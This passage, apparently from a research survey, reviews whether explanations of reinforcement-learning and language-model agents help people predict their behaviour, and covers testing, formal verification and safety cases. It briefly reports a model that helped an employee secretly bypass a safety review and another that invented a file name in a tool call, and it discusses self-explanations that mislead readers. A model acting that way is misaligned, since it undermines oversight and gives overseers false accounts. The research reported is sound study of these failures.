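| SARFA map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers per explanation, chance could move a score by about four percentage points either way, so the results for the last two are consistent with guessing. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action could serve as the no-explanation condition, and the saliency maps did no better than that description. For all four goals, the most common answer from people who saw the maps was wrong. They most often thought that the agent trying to die was eating dots. However, SARFA's designers built it to explain single actions, not goals.

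Only people who saw the training clips beat chance for all four goals, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for dots to 69.3% for energy pills and ghosts. People who saw reward forecasts reached 50.5% for losing a life but were close to chance for the rest. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from a minus sign. People who saw descriptions of the next action reached 46.5% for survival, but they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, more than any other goal, so part of their accuracy probably came from a preference for that answer.

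The training clips were the only explanations for which more confident answers were generally more accurate. With descriptions of the next action, people felt confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, but only 28% of those were right. They felt they understood these descriptions almost as well as the clips, although their accuracy was barely half as high. The reward forecasts got the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. For each kind of explanation, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people thought they understood it and how many goals they identified. A developer who chose a tool by these ratings could easily pick one that doesn't work.

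The scores may understate what a careful reader could do. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. The test also counts the training reward as the correct answer. For the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun, that answer would be "the coin", and a developer who gave it would mispredict what the agent does when the coin moves.

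### Describing an agent well but predicting it badly

Saliency maps had already given disappointing results on next actions. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that maps of important objects and plain screenshots were equally helpful to people predicting a Pac-Man agent. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared maps with another kind of explanation, which splits the agent's Q-value into parts:

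Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

Each part Q_c is the expected future reward of one type, such as damage to enemies or damage to friends, and appears as a bar on a chart. Suppose one attack has expected rewards of +100 for destroying an enemy and −30 for harming a friend, while another has +60 and 0. The totals are 70 and 60, so the agent chooses the first attack, and the bars show the expected harm to a friend that comes with it.

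The participants were 124 students, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Before each attack, they predicted which object the agent would choose. They then saw what it did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, depending on their group. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

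Students who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Only eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, mentioned a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking enemies, because it had learned its Q-values while still making random exploratory moves that sometimes hit friends. It no longer made such moves after training.

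Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the most helpful explanation varied from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least 75% of the students without any explanation were right, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. At others, where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group did no better than guessing. At three decisions, the students with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. Too much information seems to have been part of the problem, as the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

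### Asking why, and why not

Causal explanations have done better. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts from a hand-drawn graph of which quantities in a game affect which others. During training, a program learns how strongly each action changes each quantity. It can then explain a decision by following the graph from the action to the reward. For example, if someone asks why an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II doesn't build barracks, the program's answer is that more supply depots are preferable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

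The researchers divided 120 people, recruited online, into four equal groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent, with or without explanations, and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
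| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations helped people predict the agent's behavior significantly better than either no explanation or the list of relevant variables. If only correct predictions count, people who saw these explanations got about 5.5 of the eight right, compared with 4.2 for people without explanations, but they still got nearly a third wrong. The explanations did not significantly raise trust, and Madumal and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

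Drawing the graph by hand is practical for a game simplified to four actions and nine variables. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) instead learns the links from recorded games, although experts still choose the quantities. The study tested the causal models with eight people who had each played strategy games for over seven years. With the models, participants correctly predicted what would happen a few steps later in all eight cases. Without them, they were right in four out of eight, even though they could look back at earlier states and see how much each input had contributed. The result is promising, but the study was exploratory and too small for a reliable comparison.

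### Diagnosing failures and following a team

An explanation can also help people work out why an agent failed. In the coffee-making study by Singh and colleagues, 37 people saw pictures of what the agent had expected its world to look like, and 33 did not. Each person watched four failures and, for each one, chose an object and a description of what had happened to it. Someone guessing at random had a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right.

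| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

These are large differences, and the pictures didn't make people slower. The hardest case is perhaps the most important for a developer, because the missing object had no role in the task and few people would think to check it. But participants already knew that something had gone wrong and had a video of it. To predict the failure beforehand, they would have had to work out which of many possible changes the agent couldn't handle. People who saw the pictures also reported more trust, even though they had watched only failures.

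Predicting what several agents will do at once is even harder, because each follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises such a team in a diagram showing which robots complete each task and which tasks must come first. In its user study, twenty people answered on average 4.25 of six questions correctly with these diagrams and 3.1 with a separate graph for each robot. Participants learned their scores before rating the explanations, but their ratings differed significantly on only one of seven scales, completeness.

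In a second study, 21 people read answers to questions such as "When do these robots do this task?" The new explanations say that another task "may" have to come first if the recordings leave the order unclear, while the older kind lists only definite conditions. People made significantly more correct predictions with the new explanations and this time also preferred them on all seven scales. Neither study had a group without explanations. Some questions, such as whether one task must always precede another, test how well people read a summary more than how well they anticipate what the robots will do.

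### Why success in familiar states is weak evidence

Most of these studies asked about the conditions that the explanations came from. In half of the StarCraft tasks, people had to combine causes they had seen in different clips, and they did slightly worse there, but the game itself had not changed. Good predictions in familiar states put only loose limits on how well people will do at test time. If a share q of the states at test time is unfamiliar, a person's overall accuracy is

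A = (1 − q)A_familiar + qA_unfamiliar

Suppose a study finds that developers predict 90% of an agent's actions in familiar states, and half the states at test time are unfamiliar. Their overall accuracy at test time could then be anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on how well they predict the agent's actions in unfamiliar states.

People make assumptions about behaviour they haven't seen, and a convincing explanation of familiar behaviour can encourage the wrong ones. In the four-room study, people who had watched ordinary training clips did far worse than guessing when the agent started in a new room. The most successful explanation in the Ms. Pac-Man study has the same weakness, because it shows what the agent did in the most similar training state. If π_down starts in the bottom row, the most similar state in its training recordings is in the top row, so the clip shows it moving right.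 Zhang and colleagues likewise describe their causal models as faithful to the policy over the recorded trajectories.

Testing people on new layouts doesn't fully solve this. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people how two simulated robots behave and asked them to predict the robots' actions in grids they had not seen. People who worked out the robot's rewards and reasoned from them predicted best. But these robots acted optimally in every grid, so knowing their rewards was enough. Someone who reasoned the same way about π_down would wrongly expect it to climb from the bottom row towards the goal. To test whether an explanation helps people avoid this mistake, a study has to include agents that fail in some of the new conditions, and it has to ask people for predictions before they see the result.

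### Would developers do better?

The results may have been poor because the participants were the wrong people. The median participant in the Ms. Pac-Man study finished the survey, which included 16 questions about goals, in 14 minutes. A developer could spend days on one agent, would know how training goes wrong, and could run the agent again to check a suspicion. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite a survey of deployed systems in which the main users of explanations were engineers debugging their own models, not the public.

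The reply is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, prior knowledge of AI and of the game, age, gender and education together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Experience with StarCraft didn't predict people's scores in the causal study either. It is hard to conclude much about professionals from either result, because being familiar with AI or a game is different from having trained and debugged agents. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), which reports interviews with ten practitioners, noted that it was largely unclear what they wanted from explanations or whether existing methods provided it.

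A small experiment in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) came closer to a developer's task. Thirteen people with some knowledge of computer science and AI had to find what made a driving agent go out of control, a fault meant to imitate an agent entering states outside its training. Eight could query the agent's behaviour with a tool called ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS clips. According to Rachum and colleagues, the HIGHLIGHTS group had more correct ideas at first, and ASQ-IT showed an advantage only once people began testing their ideas. This suggests that one-off surveys may understate the value of tools that people can use repeatedly, though thirteen people are too few to confirm it.

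Experts can also misjudge which explanations will help them. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked three specialists to rate descriptions of how an agent's behaviour had changed during training. The specialists gave high ratings to the 14 descriptions written by a language model, but only three of these significantly helped other language models tell early behaviour from late. A further user study found that people could not use most of them.

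Rachum and colleagues propose to measure usefulness by repair. They plan to give a coding agent, standing in for the developer, a broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, and to score the repaired agent's performance P by

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

limited to between 0 and 1. One planned case is a controller for cooling a data centre that trained on summer weather and has to work in winter. The plan also includes a coder who gets the program, the trained agent and the environment, but no explanation. If that coder scores 0.70 and one with saliency maps scores 0.75, the maps get credit for only 0.05. Rachum and colleagues expect that at least one method will lower the score for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They have not yet run the comparison, and a method that helps a language model may not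 help a person.

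## What can testing and formal verification establish that explanations cannot?

A developer can estimate how often an agent will fail by running enough test episodes, and can sometimes use formal verification to prove that a particular failure never happens. Both results hold only under the conditions of the test or the proof. Understanding the agent well may let a developer predict many of its actions, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Explanations can still help the developer choose which conditions to test or verify.

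### What a clean test run proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of all episodes. The chance that n independent test episodes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The calculation doesn't require understanding the policy, and it is the same for a three-node decision tree and a large neural network.

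The bound applies only to the conditions that produced the episodes. π_down would pass any number of tests from the top-left cell of the twelve-cell grid, yet it fails in about 27% of episodes on the slippery floor. If a share q of the episodes after release comes from conditions the developer never sampled, the failure rate could be as high as

(1 − q)(3/n) + q

With 3,000 clean episodes and q at 1%, this is about 1.1%. Further testing in the old conditions could never bring it below 1%.

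Even under the right conditions, detecting rare disasters can take an enormous number of tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers one accident worse than the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To justify releasing the car, the company has to show that it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. By the formula above, this takes about 300 million miles without an accident. In the paper's experiments, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A developer who tested it for 300,000 episodes, more than were used to train it, would still have a 6.5% chance of never seeing it fall.

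### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues find failures sooner by testing the agent where it is likely to fail. A good agent fails too rarely for a program to learn where failures are likely, so the program learns from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often.

1. During training, record the start of each episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
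2. Train a network to predict the chance of failure from this information.
3. Draw many possible starts at random and run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
4. Repeat with new starts until the agent fails.

The table shows the median cost of finding one failure, across five agents per task.

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving around a track without hitting a wall | 1,000 episodes, 2.7 hours | 5 episodes, 1.1 minutes |
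| Keeping a humanoid upright | 110,000 episodes, 77 hours | 33 episodes, 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, which is still far less than random testing took.

The share of failures in a guided test exaggerates the failure rate, because the test picks difficult starts on purpose. To correct for this, the developer can give a failure less weight the more often its start comes up in the test compared with ordinary use:

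estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [D(xₜ)/G(xₜ)] cₜ

Here D(x) is the probability of start x in ordinary use, G(x) is its probability in the guided test, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose 1% of starts are difficult, and the agent fails from a tenth of those and never from the others. The true failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random episodes, a developer would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none. If half of the 1,000 episodes begin from difficult starts, about 50 of them fail. Each failure counts for D(x)/G(x) = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate and is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

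To estimate the driving agent's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 guided episodes or 11,000 random ones. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 guided episodes or 510,000 random ones. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 versions never failed, so they could not rank those 36. The version chosen by guided testing was more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

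The predictor reduces the testing needed only if the finished agent fails in much the same situations as its earlier versions. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the predictor may steer tests away from it, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues also drew all their starting conditions from the training distribution, so their method finds rare failures in familiar conditions but would never put π_down in the bottom row.

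Other programs search more widely by altering states of the environment until the agent fails. No agent could survive some of these states, such as one in which an enemy is about to hit a player who has nowhere to go. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) filters these out by running a set of trained policies from each candidate state. The method keeps a state only if at least one policy survives, and defines its difficulty as the share of policies that fail. To avoid collecting thousands of versions of one problem, it sorts the states by how confident the policies are and how much their behaviour varies, and keeps only the most difficult state of each type.

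Betten and colleagues tried this on small versions of four Atari games, counting a failure if the game ended within ten steps. An existing search program had collected at least 20,000 failures of a single policy for each game. Other policies could survive in 89% of these states in Seaquest but only 38% in Space Invaders, and they suspect that many of the rest were unsolvable. A developer who counted every failure might therefore blame the policy for states that no policy could survive. Twenty policies that weren't used to select the states also failed more often on states chosen with 15 policies than on states chosen with one, by about 17 percentage points in Breakout and 5 to 10 points in the other games.

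A test suite like this is useful early in development, because a team can run it on every new version of an agent. But the failure rate on the suite is a poor estimate of the failure rate after release. Nobody knows how often the states in the suite come up in ordinary use, so the team can't weight the results to correct for how those states were selected.

### Easier games, lower scores

An agent may fail in an altered environment only because the environment has become harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by making games easier. Their tool, HackAtari, changes Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs, and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Frostbite, where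 the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, another lines up the blocks and holds them still.

To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited people online to play one of 15 games each. (The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.) Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that chase the player constantly, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

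The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep networks, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variations. The SCoBots, whose policies are readable decision trees over lists of objects, had the smallest drop, about 20% overall on a larger set of games. Colour changes barely affected them because their trees don't use raw pixels, but they lost 30% or more on six of the 15 variations. A readable policy may therefore still perform worse after a change, even one that makes the task easier.

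The comparison slightly favors people. They played the variation last, after half an hour of practice, and as beginners they had more room to improve than agents that already played at a high level. IMPALA's average score stayed above that of human experts even on the variations. The paper's title is also broader than its experiments support, since each agent learned a single game from scratch. The results don't cover today's general-purpose models, which train on a vast range of material.

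For a developer with a specialised agent, the finding is still alarming. No number of successful episodes in the original Freeway would have bounded the failure rate with the cars stopped. But the drop in score alone doesn't establish the cause. Blüml and colleagues attribute the drops to shortcuts, which is plausible, and Pong provides direct evidence for it. In other games the network may only have reacted badly to an unfamiliar screen. In Kangaroo, one variation removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, so an agent that earns its points by punching monkeys can no longer earn them. Its score would fall because it had been pursuing the wrong goal, which calls for a different repair.

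### Proving a property of one decision

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which sampling cannot. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the methods into those that prove properties of a single decision and those that prove properties of whole trajectories.

A proof about a single decision involves the network f, a set X of inputs, and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if

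there is an x in X such that f(x) is in Y

Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that measures distances with a laser scanner and can move forward, left or right. An obstacle is directly ahead. X contains the sensor readings for this situation, together with all readings that differ from them by no more than the sensor's possible error. The robot takes the action with the highest score, so the developer has to prove that

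max(y_left, y_right) > y_forward for every x in X

Some programs search for an input that breaks the property. If a program finds one, the developer can replay and study that case. If the program rules out every possible input, the property holds.

Other programs calculate limits on the network's outputs. Suppose the sensor error, e, can be anything from 0 to 1, the score for "left" is 1 − e/2, and the score for "forward" is 0.8 − e/2. Left always wins by 0.2. But a program that bounds each score separately finds only that left is at least 0.5 and forward is at most 0.8, so forward might win by up to 0.3. These extremes can't occur together, because left scores 0.5 only when e is 1 and forward scores 0.8 only when e is 0. The program can tighten its bounds by splitting the range of e. If it uses halves, forward might still win by up to 0.05. If it uses quarters, left wins by at least 0.075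 in each, which proves that left always wins.

Splitting also makes verification slow. If the program divided each of a robot's 48 sensor readings into four, it would have to check 4⁴⁸ pieces, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Practical tools split only where the bounds are too loose, and can handle the small networks common in reinforcement learning. But the problem is NP-hard, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

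Finding every input in X that leads to an unsafe action is harder still, but the resulting map is a global explanation of where the policy goes wrong. A developer could use it to collect training data or add a safeguard. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, to map the unsafe inputs of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. A method based partly on sampling covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. A developer couldn't treat everything outside the faster method's map as safe, because it missed almost a tenth of the unsafe region.

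### Why safe decisions can still end in a crash

A policy that is proved to brake near obstacles may still hit one. Suppose a developer has proved that a car's policy brakes as hard as it can whenever there is an obstacle within 10 metres. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it starts to brake at 10 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second. The policy acts correctly in every situation the proof covers, but it fails to brake earlier, when the obstacle is still 40 metres away.

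To rule out the crash, the developer has to prove something about whole trajectories. If X₀ is the set of possible starts, the property is

sₜ is not a collision, for every s₀ in X₀ and every t ≥ 0

One way to prove this is to find a condition that is true at the start and that the policy never breaks. For the car, the condition is that its safety margin

m = d − v²/(2a)

is never negative, where d is the distance to the obstacle. During full braking, each metre the car travels reduces both d and the stopping distance by one metre, so m stays the same. A policy that always brakes fully before m reaches zero will therefore stop in time. The developer only has to prove that any single step that begins with m at zero or above also ends that way. These one-step proofs do add up, because each step begins in a state that the proof already covers. Control engineers call a function used in this way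 a control barrier function. Some systems also calculate it while the agent runs, and override any action that would make it negative.

The proof requires a model of the environment, which here is the value of a. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, it needs 80 metres to stop, so a proof for dry roads no longer applies. Bastani and colleagues' Pong proof was limited to a simplified game for the same reason. For an agent that sees through a camera, the model would also have to describe what the camera shows in each state.

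If nobody can find a suitable condition, a program can calculate which states the agent could reach after one step, two steps and so on. The program has to overestimate this set, and the overestimate grows with every step, so the set may eventually include collisions that could never happen. For agents with a memory, the program also has to work out which memory states can arise. According to Marzari and colleagues, there are no standard benchmarks for proofs about whole trajectories, and most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated. Proofs that rely on this assumption offer little protection when the dynamics are wrong, which is one of the main reasons that agents fail at test time.

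### Turning explanations into tests and properties

Someone has to choose which conditions to sample in testing or which property to prove in formal verification, and explanations can help with that choice.

An explanation can suggest how to change the environment. For instance, the Pong variation in which the opponent stands still tests a suspicion that came from reading a policy. To build it, Blüml and colleagues found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. While that value indicates that the ball is heading towards the agent, their program keeps resetting the opponent to its previous position. The program alters only a few bytes, and the variation can be used to test any agent.

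Rules extracted from a policy can also reveal where it is inconsistent. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method for finding such inconsistencies.

1. Run the agent for 600 episodes and extract rules about which actions it takes or avoids in which situations. Discard any rule that is less than 90% accurate or applies in less than 1% of cases.
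2. Extend each rule to related situations, using relations that a person has supplied.
3. Run the agent again while enforcing the extended rules, by forcing the actions they require and blocking the ones they forbid.
4. If the agent earns significantly more reward than before, record a weakness.

The relations come from metamorphic testing, which checks software when nobody knows the right answers. A tester who doesn't know the factorial of 50 can still check that the program's answer is 50 times its answer for 49. Similarly, a tester doesn't need to know the best move in every Pac-Man position to say that the game should work the same way after a 90-degree rotation.

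One Pac-Man agent, for example, had learned not to go north when there was a wall and no food in that direction. Tappler and colleagues extended the rule to the other three directions, and enforcing it raised the agent's reward. The agent had evidently learned to avoid some walls better than others. Because the test starts from a readable rule, the developer also learns what is wrong, which a drop in score alone doesn't reveal.

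Tappler and colleagues applied the method to five agents in each of six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. In the Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of the extended rules exposed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated rules. In three of the driving tasks, the random rules found more. When the task was merging onto a highway, 24% of the random rules exposed a weakness, compared with 16% of the extended rules. Either the relations for driving were poorly chosen, or those agents had weaknesses unrelated to symmetry. Some of the weaknesses may be due to chance. The team tested around a hundred rule sets per agent in most environments and counted any improvement with p below 0.05, so the 5% success rate in one highway task is weak evidence of real faults.

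Enforcing several of the helpful rules together produced better agents. On the largest Pac-Man level, it raised the average reward from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the agent for twice as long gave an average of 1,552. This suggests that the rules corrected a problem that more of the same training would not.

LEGIBLE measures success by reward, so it can't reveal that the reward is wrong. It also enforces rules only in the situations that come up while the agent runs. In the twelve-cell grid, a rule about the lower rows would never apply to π_down in episodes that start at the top left. A developer would have to combine the method with new starting positions or an altered environment to test how the agent handles change.

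An extracted rule can also suggest a property to prove. For the Pac-Man agent, X would be all inputs with a wall to the east and no food in that direction, and Y would be all outputs in which "east" has the highest score. A solver could then look for situations in which the agent walks into the wall, including ones that never came up in 600 episodes. The proof would be about the network itself, so it wouldn't matter that the rule was only 90% accurate.

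### Explanations in a safety case

In industries such as aviation, a developer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build one for a component that uses machine learning. The developer can use testing, formal verification or both to show that the component meets a safety requirement, and may add other methods. A developer who relies on a proof must also show that the formal model represents the real component and that the assumptions about its surroundings hold. The guidance treats interpretability mainly as a property to evaluate. If people need to understand the system's outputs to use it safely, experts should check that they can.

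*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this process to reinforcement learning. It mentions explainability only as background, and all the evidence in its worked example comes from tests and model checking, a form of verification that examines every possible path through a simplified model. In the example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. One team trained the vehicle, and a separate team verified it.

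| Evidence | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |
| 250 trials starting close to the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials and the model checking, but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. The model checking couldn't have revealed these failures because the team had estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 ordinary trials, which covered the same conditions as the random test. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should reconsider their training and test plans.

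Even the passing results are less certain than they look. The 60.8% success rate comes from 500 trials, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. An average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones also doesn't show that every mission stayed under 20. An explanation wouldn't have fixed either problem. It might have suggested the trials near the obstacle, but the verification team thought of them without one.

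EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives explanations a larger role in its guidance on machine learning. It expects a developer to identify who needs explanations during development and why. At a minimum, these explanations should help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. The guidance mentions saliency maps and simplified local models only as examples of possible methods, and describes the whole area as a subject of current research. EASA asks for explanations in addition to its other assurance requirements. In 2026, it opened for comment a proposed new edition that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning.

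*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* explores what such a safety case might involve, using a hypothetical trial in which an agent recommends instructions for aircraft over London and a human controller decides whether to pass them on. The agent is tiny by current standards, with about 8,320 parameters, yet the choice of explanation methods is still "under investigation". The case study leaves open whether an agent that performs well should count as safe if its developers can't fully explain its recommendations. According to the study, if the reward gives too little weight to a rare but critical situation, the agent will be consistently wrong in ways that explanations alone are unlikely to reveal. Its suggestions include comparing the agent's recommendations in live traffic with what experienced controllers would expect.

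## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for behavior such as completing tasks. The result is still a policy, π(a|s), but the state is a long text containing the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the output of its tools. The action is whatever the model writes next, which could be a reply to the user or a command that deletes a folder.

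Methods that need a short list of inputs or actions mostly don't work for language-model agents. Methods that use selected clips, altered situations or internal features all have counterparts. A language model can also give reasons for its actions in words, which a Pac-Man agent can't. In experiments, those reasons have helped other language models predict the model's answers to similar questions, but they have helped people much less.

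### Methods that need a short list

VIPER's decision trees test a few meaningful numbers, such as the position of a ball. A conversation has no obvious numbers like these, and a small tree that tested for individual words would miss most of what affects the reply. STACHE's search of a single state's neighbours is no easier to apply. Suppose a prompt, the text the model receives, has 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the model's vocabulary has 100,000. About 100 million prompts then differ from this one by a single token, and most make no sense. A tree could still describe one narrow decision, such as whether the model approves a loan given six facts about the applicant, but it would cover only prompts in that form.

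Q-value gaps are hard to use because a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, not an estimate of future reward. A developer could train a separate network to estimate the reward. But an agent that can type any command could do something disastrous at almost every step, so the gap between its best and worst actions would almost always be large. Amir and Amir raised the same concern about games with many actions. Next-token entropy is also a problem because it partly measures the model's choice of wording. A model may be undecided between "Sure" and "Of course" but certain about what it will do next.

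Coverage is also harder to judge. Users can type anything, and the web pages the agent opens can contain anything, so no list of test situations is complete.

### Transcripts and edited prompts

A developer can still pick out revealing moments by having another language model read transcripts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a program that does this and then tests explanations of what it finds.

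1. Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigating agent run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

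For one prompt, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating agent renamed the inputs a and b, only one response in 30 contained the error. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, a shortcut like watching the opponent's paddle in Pong. Knowing this helps a developer predict which other functions Gemma will explain incorrectly.

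Other investigations explained how models used tools or responded to instructions. In one case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to respond with no other text. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing. In another, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A developer who saw only the original transcripts might conclude that these models are generally deceptive, and would then mispredict how they behave under other instructions.

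The choice of transcripts depends on what the second model flags as unexpected, so CHIVE can miss dangers that this model doesn't flag. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, and treat only the measured effects of the edits as fact. An investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a developer could afford thousands, but each starts from a single behaviour on a single prompt.

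### Predicting answers from the model's own reasons

Asking the model why it did something takes even less effort. Its stated reasons are a policy explanation, so researchers can check whether they help people predict what it does. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a person can infer a model's answers to related questions from its explanation of one answer. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation misled the reader about how it would behave.

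Chen and colleagues found that explanations from the models of the time had low precision, meaning the models' answers often didn't match what people inferred from them. Precision also didn't correlate with how plausible an explanation sounded, so a developer couldn't pick out the reliable explanations by reading them.

Newer models do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Another language model, the predictor, saw the first question and its answer and predicted the answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it.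 The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 83%, it adds 8 of the 25 points still available, so the score is 32%. Averaged over five predictors, the scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%, or gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

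Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The first decision fits both the stated principle and a rule of sparing the women, so only the changed case could show which rule predicts the model's behaviour. Similarly, the first move in the twelve-cell grid fits both π_up and π_down.

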